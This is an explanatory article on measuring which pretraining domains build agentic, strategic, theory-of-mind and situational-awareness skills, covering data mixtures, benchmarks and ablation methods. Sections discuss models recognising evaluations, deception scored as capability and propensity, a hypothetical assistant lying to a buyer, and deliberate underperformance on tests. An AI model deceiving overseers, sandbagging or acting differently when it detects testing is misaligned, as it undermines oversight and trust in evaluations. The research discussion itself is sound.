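# Measuring which pretraining domains contribute most to strategic and agentic capability

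## What a pretraining domain is and which capabilities are at issue

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. The text comes from many kinds of sources, such as web pages, computer code, scientific papers, encyclopedia entries, forum threads and stories. Researchers who study training data ask how much each kind of text contributes to what the finished model can do. They have plenty of tests for arithmetic, programming and factual knowledge, but the question is harder to answer for the abilities that matter when a model acts on its own, such as using tools over many steps, planning around other people, or recognising that someone is testing it.

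### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, training lowers the loss

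L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is the average surprise per token. The formula has no term for programming, planning or people. If a model picks up such skills at this stage, it does so because they help to predict some part of the text: the last line of a proof, the output of a program, an angry customer's reply. Hence the interest in which texts go in.

Most of the details below come from Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released the models in November 2025 along with their training data, which few developers publish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training. Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text.

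The next stage, midtraining, is still next-token prediction, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The term is recent and has no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) cites hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the phase before it and longer than the one after. According to *ReMiT* (2026), midtraining usually uses better text and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that drops quickly towards zero.

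Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. Web pages fell from about 76% of the text in pretraining to about 27% in midtraining. Code rose from 7% to 20%, and mathematics, most of it written or rewritten by other language models, made up another 19%. Midtraining also added three kinds of text that had been deliberately held back from pretraining: question-and-answer pairs, instructions with responses, and "thinking traces", in which a model reasons step by step before answering. Midtraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Ai2's own composite of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, and on its code composite from 19.8 to 31.9. Training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, then enabled the models to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. Ai2 still used this sequence of pretraining, midtraining and long-context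 training for the small models in *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026.

Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Olmo 3's training data first included trajectories, which are records of agents calling tools and receiving results, at the supervised fine-tuning stage, which used about 230,000 of them.

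Other developers define pretraining differently. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the pretraining corpus for Nvidia's model of that name includes synthetic data in the style of fine-tuning examples, for code, science and general use. Nvidia also changes the data mix about three quarters of the way through pretraining, after some 15 trillion tokens, to put more weight on quality and less on diversity. Two "only pretrained" models may therefore have been trained on quite different data.

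Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of pretraining partly because there was too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens. This data also tends to change test scores so much that it can mask the effect of other sources, which is a problem for anyone measuring a domain's contribution.

The training stages also complicate the measurement of agents. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that developers usually elicit tool use during post-training but lay the groundwork for it earlier. A base model may have learned a good deal from code or manuals and still fail at an agent's task because it has never seen the format of a tool call. Researchers therefore have to post-train each version before testing it, or use an indirect measure. The Olmo team did some of this post-training, briefly fine-tuning models trained on candidate midtraining mixes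 to see whether the gains survived.

### Domains and their borders

A domain is a class of training text that shares a source, a topic or a format. (It has nothing to do with domain names on the web, though the two words do collide in this literature.) The shares of the training tokens that come from each domain make up the data mixture. Dolma 3 Mix, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, looks like this when its makers cut it by source:

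| Source | Kind of text | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| olmOCR science PDFs | Academic documents | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Stack-Edu | Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| FineMath 3+ | Web pages with mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
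| arXiv | Papers with their LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic text | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The Olmo team chose each domain's share of the training mix, and these shares differ a lot from those in the available text. Code is about 1.5% of the available text but nearly 7% of the mix, and the model trains on the average code token three times. It trains on the mathematical web pages four or five times. The team chose the shares by training many small models on different mixtures, with a cap on how often any domain could repeat.

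Researchers still use the corpus. *SwaFlow* (2026) trains a new family of models on it with the same weights but a different tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. *SwaFlow* counts 521 billion tokens of code and the Olmo team counts 409 billion, so the measured size of a domain varies somewhat between teams.

The table has no row for fiction, dialogue, psychology or writing about AI. Most of Dolma 3's text of these kinds is presumably in the 76% that came from the web, and dividing the data by source doesn't separate it out. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this problem in *Organize the Web*. They defined 24 topics (such as Science & Technology, or Home & Hobbies) and 24 formats (such as Academic Writing, Tutorial or Q&A Forum), had a large language model label a sample of pages, and trained small classifiers to apply the same labels across 200 billion tokens.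 A page's topic carried little information about its format, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully redundant).

Topic and format both seem to be meaningful ways to divide web text. Wettig and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on reweighted versions of the same web text and tested them on nine question-answering tests. Reweighting by topic raised the average score from 51.6 to 53.7, reweighting by format raised it to 53.4, and doing both raised it to 54.6. Automatic clustering, the obvious way to avoid human judgement, mostly grouped text by topic and hardly picked up format. This is a drawback for studying dialogue, because a conversation about divorce and a legal guide to divorce would tend to land in the same cluster.

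A corpus can be cut in exponentially many ways, as Wettig and colleagues point out, and every cut has awkward cases. Take a data scientist's notebook: a paragraph explaining the problem, an equation, twenty lines of Python, a chart, another paragraph. It is code, mathematics and expository prose at once, and whoever builds the corpus has to put it somewhere. The published corpora are full of such calls:

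- FineMath is itself a subset of Common Crawl, so the "web" and "mathematics" rows of Dolma 3 come from the same place.
- Stack-Edu treats Markdown, a notation for formatting ordinary prose, as one of its programming languages.
- Wettig and colleagues file mathematics under Science & Technology. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model was unsure which was which.
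- The "math" part of the midtraining mix for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, includes a filtered set of code called CodeSearchNet, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes.

In the last case, someone who removed the "math" domain from that mix and saw programming scores fall might wrongly attribute the drop to the loss of mathematics rather than the loss of the code inside that domain.

### Four capabilities

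The terms for an agent's capabilities are less precise than the terms for data, and people often use these capability terms interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose someone asks an AI assistant to sell an old bicycle online.

Agentic capability is skill at finishing multi-step tasks by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to results. For example, an assistant posting an online listing finds the photographs, fills in the listing, sees that the site has rejected a picture for being too large, shrinks it and tries again.

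Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. For example, when a buyer asks whether he could possibly collect a bicycle before Saturday, the assistant infers that he has plans for the weekend and thinks other people may be interested in it.

Strategic capability is skill at planning towards a goal while allowing for what other agents know, want and will do. For example, an assistant selling something might hold its price until Thursday, because the buyer will have fewer alternatives by then, and keep talking to a second buyer in case the first walks away. Strategic capability draws on theory of mind but requires more, since many people who read others well still bargain badly.

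Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. In a simple case, an assistant selling someone's bicycle knows that it cannot hand the bicycle over itself, so it checks when the owner will be home. It might also notice that the marketplace has only one listing and that the buyer replies within milliseconds, and conclude that it is probably being tested.

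There is no reason to assume that the same texts teach all four abilities. A simple script can have some of the first and none of the others, and a model could give a subtle account of the buyer's state of mind but fail to upload the photograph.

For each of these abilities, a model's capability is distinct from its propensity, or tendency to use the ability. For example, the assistant may be able to lie convincingly to the buyer about a rival bidder without tending to do so. Training data may affect either capability or propensity without affecting the other. Lying well also takes several of the abilities above, because the assistant has to know what the buyer already believes, choose a falsehood that serves the plan, and perhaps take account of who else is reading the conversation.

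### Why measure by domain

The older reason is to avoid wasting money and data. The main pretraining run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about nine and a half days on 512 processors and then another 35 days on 1,024. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. That excludes the experiments used to find the recipe, and Olmo 3 is a modest model by industry standards. Developers don't want to have to repeat such a run to correct a bad mixture. Good text is also scarce in some domains, so developers want to know which domains' text is most worth repeating in the training data.

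The other reason is safety. A model that understands people well and plans well could be a better assistant, but it could also be better at misleading the people who supervise it. If the useful and dangerous skills came from different texts, a developer could train on the first set and leave out the second. Proposals to train a capable model without text about people depend on that being true. There is some evidence that particular texts matter for particular skills. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how the doctoral student Glenn Matlin and a co-author traced social reasoning in Olmo back to its training data and found that dialogue-rich, interpersonal writing had an outsized influence. But this doesn't show that useful and dangerous skills come from different texts, and conversations that help a model mislead people might well also teach it to be tactful.

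### Three questions about contribution

The contribution of a domain such as code can mean at least three things. The average contribution is a model's test score with the domain minus its score without it, divided by the number of training tokens from the domain. The marginal contribution is the change in score from adding one more token to those already there. The third meaning is whether the domain is necessary, so that the model would lack the capability without it, whatever data the developer used instead.

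One experiment by Ettinger and colleagues illustrates all three. They midtrained the same kind of model on three mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. The first left out mathematics, code and thinking traces. The second was the balanced mix they finally chose. The third gave extra weight to mathematics, code and thinking traces but left out question-answering and instruction data.

| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Filling gaps in code | Answering questions in free text |
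|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or thinking traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 72.5 |
| Balanced (final) mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 73.1 |
| Extra mathematics, code and thinking traces | 60.8 | 35.6 | 37.7 | 65.9 |

Increasing technical data from none to the balanced amount, a little under half of the mix, raises the mathematics score by about 30 points, which is a high average contribution. Increasing it further adds 3.5 points and lowers the free-text answer score by about 7. The marginal contribution at that point is small, and someone who looked only at the last two rows might conclude that technical data hardly matters.

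Returns do not always diminish this predictably. When the Olmo team tested CraneCode, a set of rewritten Python programs, 5 billion tokens of it raised the score on a programming test by 5 points, and 12.5 billion tokens raised it by 13.5. The second run was longer overall, which may account for some of the difference. But the gains from repeating documents fall off quickly after a handful of copies.

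The column on filling gaps comes closest to showing that a kind of data is necessary for a skill. In this test, a model supplies the missing middle section of a program, a skill that the Olmo team introduced at midtraining with specially rearranged code. Without that data the score is practically zero, even though the model had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary code. The skill is narrow, though, and tied to a particular format. The 27.5 in mathematics is much weaker evidence of necessity, because all three models' pretraining data included mathematics. To find out whether a model could do arithmetic without mathematical text, researchers would have to remove such text from every training stage, including from web pages where it isn't labelled.

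Contributions are even harder to measure when one domain can substitute for another. Suppose that either novels or forum arguments are enough to teach a model what people tend to want. An experimenter who removed each in turn would record two contributions of zero, even though removing both would eliminate the skill.

Which of the three numbers to use depends on the purpose. A developer adding another billion tokens needs the marginal contribution, while one trying to keep a skill out of a model needs to know whether the domain is necessary for that skill. A small average or marginal contribution doesn't guarantee that the skill will be absent without the domain, because the model may have learned the same thing from other data.

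## How planning, situational awareness and deception-related skill are scored

A domain's contribution is the difference between two test scores, so the measurement is only as reliable as the test. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks for planning, tool use and programming are fairly reliable because software can check whether an agent completed the task. Situational awareness and theory of mind are harder to score, and deception is the hardest.

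### Planning, tool use and software work

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning benchmark, built at Alibaba, of 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. In a travel task, the agent queries databases of flights, trains, hotels and attractions, then writes a minute-by-minute itinerary with itemised costs. In a shopping task, it fills a cart within a budget. The agent finds some constraints only if it looks for them, such as a museum being closed on the chosen day, or a more expensive shirt qualifying for a coupon that lowers the cart's total price. The team adjusted the databases until each task had exactly one best solution, so a program can score the answers.

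Plans get a lenient score and a strict one. For travel, the lenient score gives partial credit for common sense, such as whether the costs add up and the restaurant is open, and for meeting the user's own requirements. The strict score, case accuracy, is 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise, so a plan with one impossible connection gets 0. GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, got 85.8% on the lenient score and 35.0% on the strict one. Six other reasoning models all had strict scores below 1%, although their lenient scores ranged from 28.9% to 50.1%. A researcher comparing data mixtures with the strict score alone would see almost no difference between those six. The small models trained for such comparisons would probably also score near zero.

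Claude 4.6 Opus leads the March 2026 version of Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard with an average case accuracy of 58.9%, though newer models presumably do better. The March version changed several shopping tasks and corrected some answer keys. Between the previous version and this one, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning rose from 10.6% to 38.0% on shopping, while GPT-5 fell from 44.2% to 42.1%, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

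τ²-bench (or Tau2) tests tool use in simulated customer service. According to *BudgetBench* (2026), an agent in the original τ-bench deals with a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, follows a written policy and calls the company's software. The grader then checks the final state of the system.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, explain the advantage of checking the final state. Suppose an agent has to change Alice's address. A grader that only checks whether the tool calls ran without error will pass an agent that changed Bob's address instead. A grader that compares the calls with a reference list will fail an agent that got the right result by another route. A written checklist that mentions only Alice will pass an agent that changed both addresses. Comparing the database before and after avoids all three mistakes. It also allows part marks, which Fei and colleagues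 use as a reward in reinforcement learning:

score = correct changes / (required changes + unwanted changes).

An agent that makes three of four required changes and one small unwanted change scores 3/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Larger unwanted changes lower the score more.

τ²-bench is small, with 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. If a model has an even chance on each of 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 7 points on a single run, which is larger than many effects of training data. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) therefore averages 16 runs of the airline tasks and 8 of the others, to keep the standard error within 1.5 points.

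The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) covers both simple and harder tool use. According to *Atria Dawn* (2026), 40% of the score in its fourth version comes from agentic tasks (web search and memory) and 30% from multi-turn conversations. Two sets of shorter function-calling questions count for 10% each, as does a set that tests whether the model refrains from calling a tool when none is relevant.

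The same model can score very differently on two tests of tool use. A 4-billion-parameter model that Fei and colleagues trained scored 91.17% on τ²-bench but 27.25% on the multi-turn part of BFCL's third version. A claim that a domain improves tool use should therefore specify the test.

For software work, the standard benchmark has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues checked by human reviewers. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The official grader then runs the project's tests on the patched code. The BudgetBench pilot used the same tasks but scored each patch by its similarity to a reference patch, which is quicker but doesn't test whether the patch works. Turn limits also differ, with 100 in *DCAS* (2026) and 200 in the audio study. These differences make scores from different papers hard to compare, even when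 the papers name the same benchmark.

| Test | Recent score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 91.17% | Fei and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.4% | Qwen3.7-Max |
| SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor | 80.0% | Claude Fable 5 |
| DeepPlanning (strict) | 58.9% | Claude 4.6 Opus |
| BFCL version 3, multi-turn | 27.25% | Fei and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model |
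| GDPx | 12% | Best model at launch |

τ²-bench is nearly saturated, meaning that good models score too close to the ceiling for the test to separate them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a company that tests models, now lists its telecom tasks as a legacy evaluation, along with the banking tasks of the newer τ³-bench. SWE-bench Verified has little room left at the frontier. SWE-bench Pro still spread models out when Qwen published a comparison for Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 67.7% against 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, but stronger models have come out since. At the other end, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a set of professional agent tasks in November 2026 on which the best model scored 12%.

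A saturated test can still be useful for studying training data, as long as the models being compared score somewhere in the middle. GDPx would be almost useless for comparing two one-billion-parameter models trained on different amounts of fiction, because both would score zero.

### Giving every model the same fine-tuning

A base model trained without examples of tool calls may write the tool's reply or the customer's next message itself, or fail to stop. These errors matter more in long tasks, and the training tasks built by Fei and colleagues average 69 tool calls. If every call has to be right, an agent that gets 99% of calls right finishes about half of these tasks (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50), and one that gets 95% right finishes about 3%.

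The problem also affects tests that don't involve agents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026) compares the team's base model with several others on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 38.1% with one worked example in the prompt and close to zero without one. The example showed the model what kind of text to produce rather than teaching it to program.

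Worked examples are one remedy, but scores then depend on the quality and length of the examples. For agent tasks, the usual remedy is a short round of supervised fine-tuning, using the same data for every base model compared. The Alice AI Team does this before running τ²-bench, DeepPlanning and SWE-bench Verified, and used it to test whether pretraining should include records of agents. Reinforcement learning would raise all the scores further, but the team found that important differences between pretraining experiments appear after supervised fine-tuning alone. When a model can't yet complete a whole interaction, the team scores individual steps.

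One weakness of this method is that it measures performance after only one amount of fine-tuning. The result can mislead if there is too little fine-tuning to remove formatting errors, or so much that it teaches the skill itself. Fei and colleagues gave their 4-billion-parameter model 34,782 fine-tuning examples, followed by reinforcement learning, and it reached 43.33% on DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, about the same as GPT-5. After that much specialised training, it would be hard to tell what any pretraining domain had contributed. A fine-tuning set can also favour one pretraining mixture, for example if its tool calls look like code and one of the models was pretrained on more code. A sensible check is to repeat the comparison with a different fine-tuning set, or with half as much of the same set, and see whether the models rank in the same order.

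### Counting several attempts

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it on another try. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so its pass@8 is about 57%. With 32 attempts, the figure rises to about 97%. This makes pass@k useful for base models, which often can solve a problem but lose credit because of a formatting error. The problems must be hard to solve by luck, because guessing on yes-or-no questions gives a pass@8 of 99.6%.

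The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can change the conclusion. On LiveCodeBench without worked examples, the Alice AI Team's model solved 60.4% of problems in one attempt and 82.9% in eight, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 51.9% and 82.1%. The gap shrinks from 8.5 points with one attempt to less than one point with eight, so the models can solve about the same share of problems, but the Alice AI Team's model does so more reliably. If two data mixtures produced this pattern, it would suggest that the better one had improved reliability but hardly extended what the model could do.

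The same figures show that problems differ a lot in difficulty. If the Alice model had a 60.4% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, eight attempts would solve nearly all of them. But 17% remained unsolved, so the formula has to use each problem's own chance of success rather than the average.

### When loss and benchmarks disagree

The easiest score to compute is held-out loss, the model's average prediction error on text kept out of training. It requires no fine-tuning or simulated customers, but it can be a poor guide to the model's capabilities.

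The Alice AI Team used held-out loss to predict the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step). As a check, it halved the predicted batch size and adjusted the learning rate to match. Ten benchmarks improved significantly, one got worse and 48 showed no significant change. The team then ranked models by held-out loss and by average benchmark score. The two rankings agreed only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance if the figure counts pairs of models in the same order. Rankings based on loss on other texts agreed with the benchmark ranking much more often, at 94% for a selected set of code, 93% for benchmark data and 87% for selected web pages. The 94% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the team chose code that agreed with programming benchmarks. The models also came from a search for training settings, and loss may behave differently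 when the data mixture changes.

Averaging explains much of the mismatch between loss and reasoning ability. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a held-out text depend on careful reasoning, such as the final figure in a calculation. One model improves its loss by 0.3 on those tokens only, which lowers its average loss by 0.003. Another improves by 0.01 on all the other tokens, by predicting names and stock phrases better, which lowers its average by 0.0099. The second model then has the lower average loss even though the first is better at reasoning.

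Held-out text is itself a mixture of domains, which makes it harder to compare models trained on different mixtures. A model trained on extra code will tend to do well on held-out text that contains a lot of code, whether or not it has become better at planning a trip.

### Situational awareness

The best-known test of situational awareness is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* introduced its first version, which has two kinds of question. "Influence" questions test whether a model can judge how it can and cannot affect the world. "Stages" questions test whether it can tell if a piece of text probably came from a model's pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models of the time beat chance. Telling a model in the prompt that it was a language model raised its influence score by 9 to 21 points and had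 mixed effects on the stages questions. A base model, which has had no training to act as an assistant, could therefore fail simply because it doesn't take the questions to be about itself.

SAD scores also correlate with general ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a moderate correlation with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and questions whether SAD measures situational awareness specifically. If removing encyclopedias lowers a model's SAD score, the researcher has to check whether its MMLU score fell as much. The same review warns that models may recognise a public benchmark because they have memorised it. It describes the evidence on situational awareness as conflicting, though the studies it covers are from 2024 and 2025 and tested older models.

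Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on rewritten versions of SAD's questions about testing and deployment. The largest drop in accuracy ranged from 17 to 30 points across the models. Yet a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity, trained only on the original questions, still distinguished testing from deployment almost perfectly on rewrites that pushed the same model's answers below chance. The model therefore still had the information, though this doesn't show whether it would use it when acting. A change in training data could similarly lower the score without removing the knowledge.

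Newer tests measure specific abilities separately. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only whether models recognize that they are being tested, an ability that can grow during reinforcement learning. *AwarenessBench* (2026) covers 15 cognitive functions and compares 18 models with three groups of people. The models tended to lag behind people in self-awareness and in metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, and scores on some functions did not rise in step with the overall score. The separate scores are more informative than the total for measuring a pretraining domain's effect.

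### The dispute over theory-of-mind tests

Most theory-of-mind tests derive from a task for children. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the table, because Sally falsely believes the sandwich is still there. Researchers give models the story as text and mark the answer right or wrong, sometimes scoring the explanation too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite an early result in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as a six-year-old.

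Other researchers soon found that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Models correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, some of the same models still gave that answer, even though Sam could now see the popcorn.

Hu and colleagues think the two camps are partly arguing about different things. One is concerned with whether a model gives the same answers as people, and the other with whether it reaches them in the same way. A lookup table can give correct products without multiplying. Likewise, a model might answer correctly because it has memorised the test, or because it guesses that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, where forks are usually kept.

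But a wrong answer is also ambiguous. The transparent bag requires some physical reasoning as well as theory of mind, and people do worse on it too, though not as badly as the models did. The wording can also mislead, because a reader told that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag may wonder why the story mentions this and conclude that the label must be important.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models trained to reason step by step before answering. They used the classic theory of mind tests and newly written, altered versions, in case the models had seen the published ones in training. The reasoning models handled changes in wording and detail much more consistently. The researchers attribute this to greater robustness in finding the right solution, rather than to a fundamentally new kind of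 theory of mind.

This addresses the complaint about brittleness better than the one about method. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, so how the models reach their answers doesn't matter under their definition. That is enough for many safety questions, since a model that predicts a supervisor's beliefs in an unusual way can still exploit them. How the model reaches its answers matters more when tracing a skill to its training data. Psychology texts contain the Sally and Anne story along with the answer. Removing those texts could lower a model's score because it no longer remembers the test, even if it understands people just as well. Newly written tasks reduce that risk.

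Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind Your Theory* that most of these tests don't check whether a model notices that someone else's beliefs matter. In ordinary life, a person has to notice this before working out what those beliefs are. A question about where Sally will look makes it obvious that beliefs matter. When they asked GPT-4o how many layers of belief each question in two benchmarks required, it was nearly always right. They recommend interactive tests in which the model takes part and isn't told that beliefs are at issue. A scenario in which a buyer asks whether he could possibly collect a bicycle before Saturday is closer to that kind of test.

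### Deception as several skills

A typical way to test for deception is to put a model in a situation where lying would pay, and count the lies that work. The result combines capability and propensity:

rate of successful deception = chance of trying × chance of succeeding when it tries.

A deception score that counts successful lies across all trials combines how often a model tries to lie with how often it succeeds. A model that tries in 40% of trials and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts scores 10%, as does a model that tries in 10% of trials and always succeeds. A change in training data could therefore make a model try less often but succeed more often, or the reverse, without changing its score. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to lie well, unwilling to lie, or aware that it is being tested.

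Telling the model to deceive, for instance by having it play a bluffer in a game, brings the test closer to measuring capability alone, though refusals and deliberate underperformance can still distort the result. Propensity to deceive is an odd thing to measure in base models anyway, because they will continue the words of an honest or a dishonest character depending on the prompt. Giving all the models the same fine-tuning may then add a tendency to refuse that is unrelated to the pretraining data.

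Researchers can avoid some of this by scoring the skills that deception needs, one at a time:

- Modelling beliefs. The model has to say what another person knows, wrongly believes, or thinks a third person believes. Theory-of-mind tests cover this, with the problems already described.
- Keeping a false account consistent. The tester can give the model an invented story of, say, ten facts, question it at length, and count the answers that contradict the story or let the truth slip. Part of this skill is plain memory. LongMemEval, a test of finding and updating information in a long conversation, measures that part with no lying involved.
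- Recognising a test. The model sees a mixture of real and test conversations and has to sort them. The score should reflect both the tests it catches and the real conversations it wrongly flags, since a model that calls everything a test would otherwise look perfect.

These scores depend little on whether the model is inclined to deceive, so they are better suited to comparing pretraining mixtures. But together they don't measure skill at deception. A model might do well on all three and still fail to choose a lie that serves its purpose, and a mixture that weakens only one of these skills might weaken deception a great deal or not at all. To measure deception, a researcher would also have to run the whole task with instructions to deceive.

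## Retraining with a different data mixture, and laws that predict the result

Given a suitable score, the most direct way to measure what a domain contributes is to train the model again without it. Comparing existing models takes less compute, but they usually differ in other ways too. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) gives the example of Llama 2 and Code Llama. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama has had more training overall as well as more code.

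Retraining a model to test every domain at every share would take too much compute, so researchers also train many small models on different mixtures and fit a formula to the results. This formula, called a mixture law, predicts the loss or scores of models trained on untested mixtures.

### Two ways to leave a domain out

An experimenter who removes a domain can either replace it with other text or train on fewer tokens. Fixed-budget substitution replaces it, so the models with and without the domain train on the same number of tokens. The additive design keeps the amount of other text the same, so the model with the domain trains on more tokens.

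Write S(d, o) for the score of a model trained on d tokens from the domain and o tokens of other text. Then

fixed-budget effect = S(d, o) − S(0, o + d)

additive effect = S(d, o) − S(0, o).

The additive effect exceeds the fixed-budget effect by S(0, o + d) − S(0, o), which is the gain from training for longer on other text. The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose 20 billion tokens of recipes add half a point to a programming score, and 20 billion more tokens of ordinary web pages would have added a whole point. The additive effect of recipes is +0.5 and the fixed-budget effect is −0.5. Both are correct, but only the fixed-budget effect helps a developer with a set amount of computing time.

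Petty and colleagues ran both designs for code (they call the fixed-budget one "competitive"). With a share m of code, the fixed-budget corpus always had 132 billion tokens, of which m × 132 billion were code. In the additive corpus, the 132 billion tokens of English web text stayed constant, so the total was

total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m).

At 50% code, that comes to 264 billion. The researchers trained five models of 374 million parameters for each mixture, starting from different random seeds, to see how much scores varied by chance. They estimate that repeating the pretraining, which covered only small models and a single domain, would take about 750 days on one of Google's AI chips.

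Both designs have weaknesses. At 90% code, the fixed-budget model sees only 13 billion tokens of English, and it may fail a test because it can't understand the question. On multiple-choice arithmetic, accuracy under the fixed budget peaked at 40 to 50% code and then tended to fall, but this design can't show whether the fall came from too much code or too little English. The additive design keeps the amount of English constant, but models with more code also get more training. Petty and colleagues therefore trained English-only models on the same total number of tokens, but comparing a code model with one of these is again a fixed-budget comparison, with a larger budget.

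### Measuring a domain against its replacement

Suppose a corpus is 20% code, 10% mathematics and 70% other text. Removing the code and scaling the rest back up to the original size divides each remaining share by 0.8.

| Domain | Full corpus | Code removed, rest scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 12.5% |
| Other text | 70% | 87.5% |

If the corpus has 100 billion tokens, 2.5 billion tokens of mathematics and 17.5 billion tokens of other text replace 20 billion tokens of code, so the experiment compares code with that blend.

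The measured contribution of code can depend heavily on what replaces it, even when the code and the test stay the same. In a hypothetical example, code is worth 5 points on a planning test, and the extra mathematics and other text that replace it are worth 2 points and 1 point. The measured contribution of code is then 5 − 3 = 2 points. If only other text replaced the code, and the last few billion tokens of it added almost nothing, the measured contribution would be about 4 points. If only mathematics replaced the code, the measured contribution might be negative.

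A report of an ablation should say what replaced the removed text, and testing at least two replacements is worthwhile. If removing code lowers a planning score by about the same amount whether web pages or mathematics replace it, the drop is probably due to the loss of code rather than the choice of replacement.

The result also depends on how much distinct text is available. If the developer has only 10 billion distinct tokens of mathematics, a corpus with 12.5 billion must repeat some, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Part of the apparent contribution of code would then come from a shortage of mathematics.

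A single ablation also gives only the average contribution between 0% and 20%. Finding the marginal contribution at 20% takes more runs, for example at 15% and 25%. Testing whether code and mathematics are substitutes takes runs that remove both. Doing all this for 24 topics, with several random seeds each, would need hundreds of full training runs.

### From many small runs to a formula

DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) was an early way to avoid such a search. As a small model trains, an algorithm shifts weight towards the domains where the model lags furthest behind a reference model. The average weights over the run then set the large model's mixture. This takes only one or two small runs, but it produces a single recommended mixture and no prediction for any other. The weights also don't depend on which test the developer cares about, so the method is of little use for measuring what a domain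 adds to a chosen skill.

Most later methods follow four steps:

1. Train many small "proxy" models, each on a different mixture, and score them.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the shares of the domains.
3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted score.
4. Train a large model on that mixture and compare it with models trained on other mixtures.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) divides the methods by how they predict a mixture's result. Some use an explicit equation, while others fit a general-purpose regression model. A third group saves even more computing by training one model per domain and averaging the models' predictions to approximate those of a model trained on the mixture.

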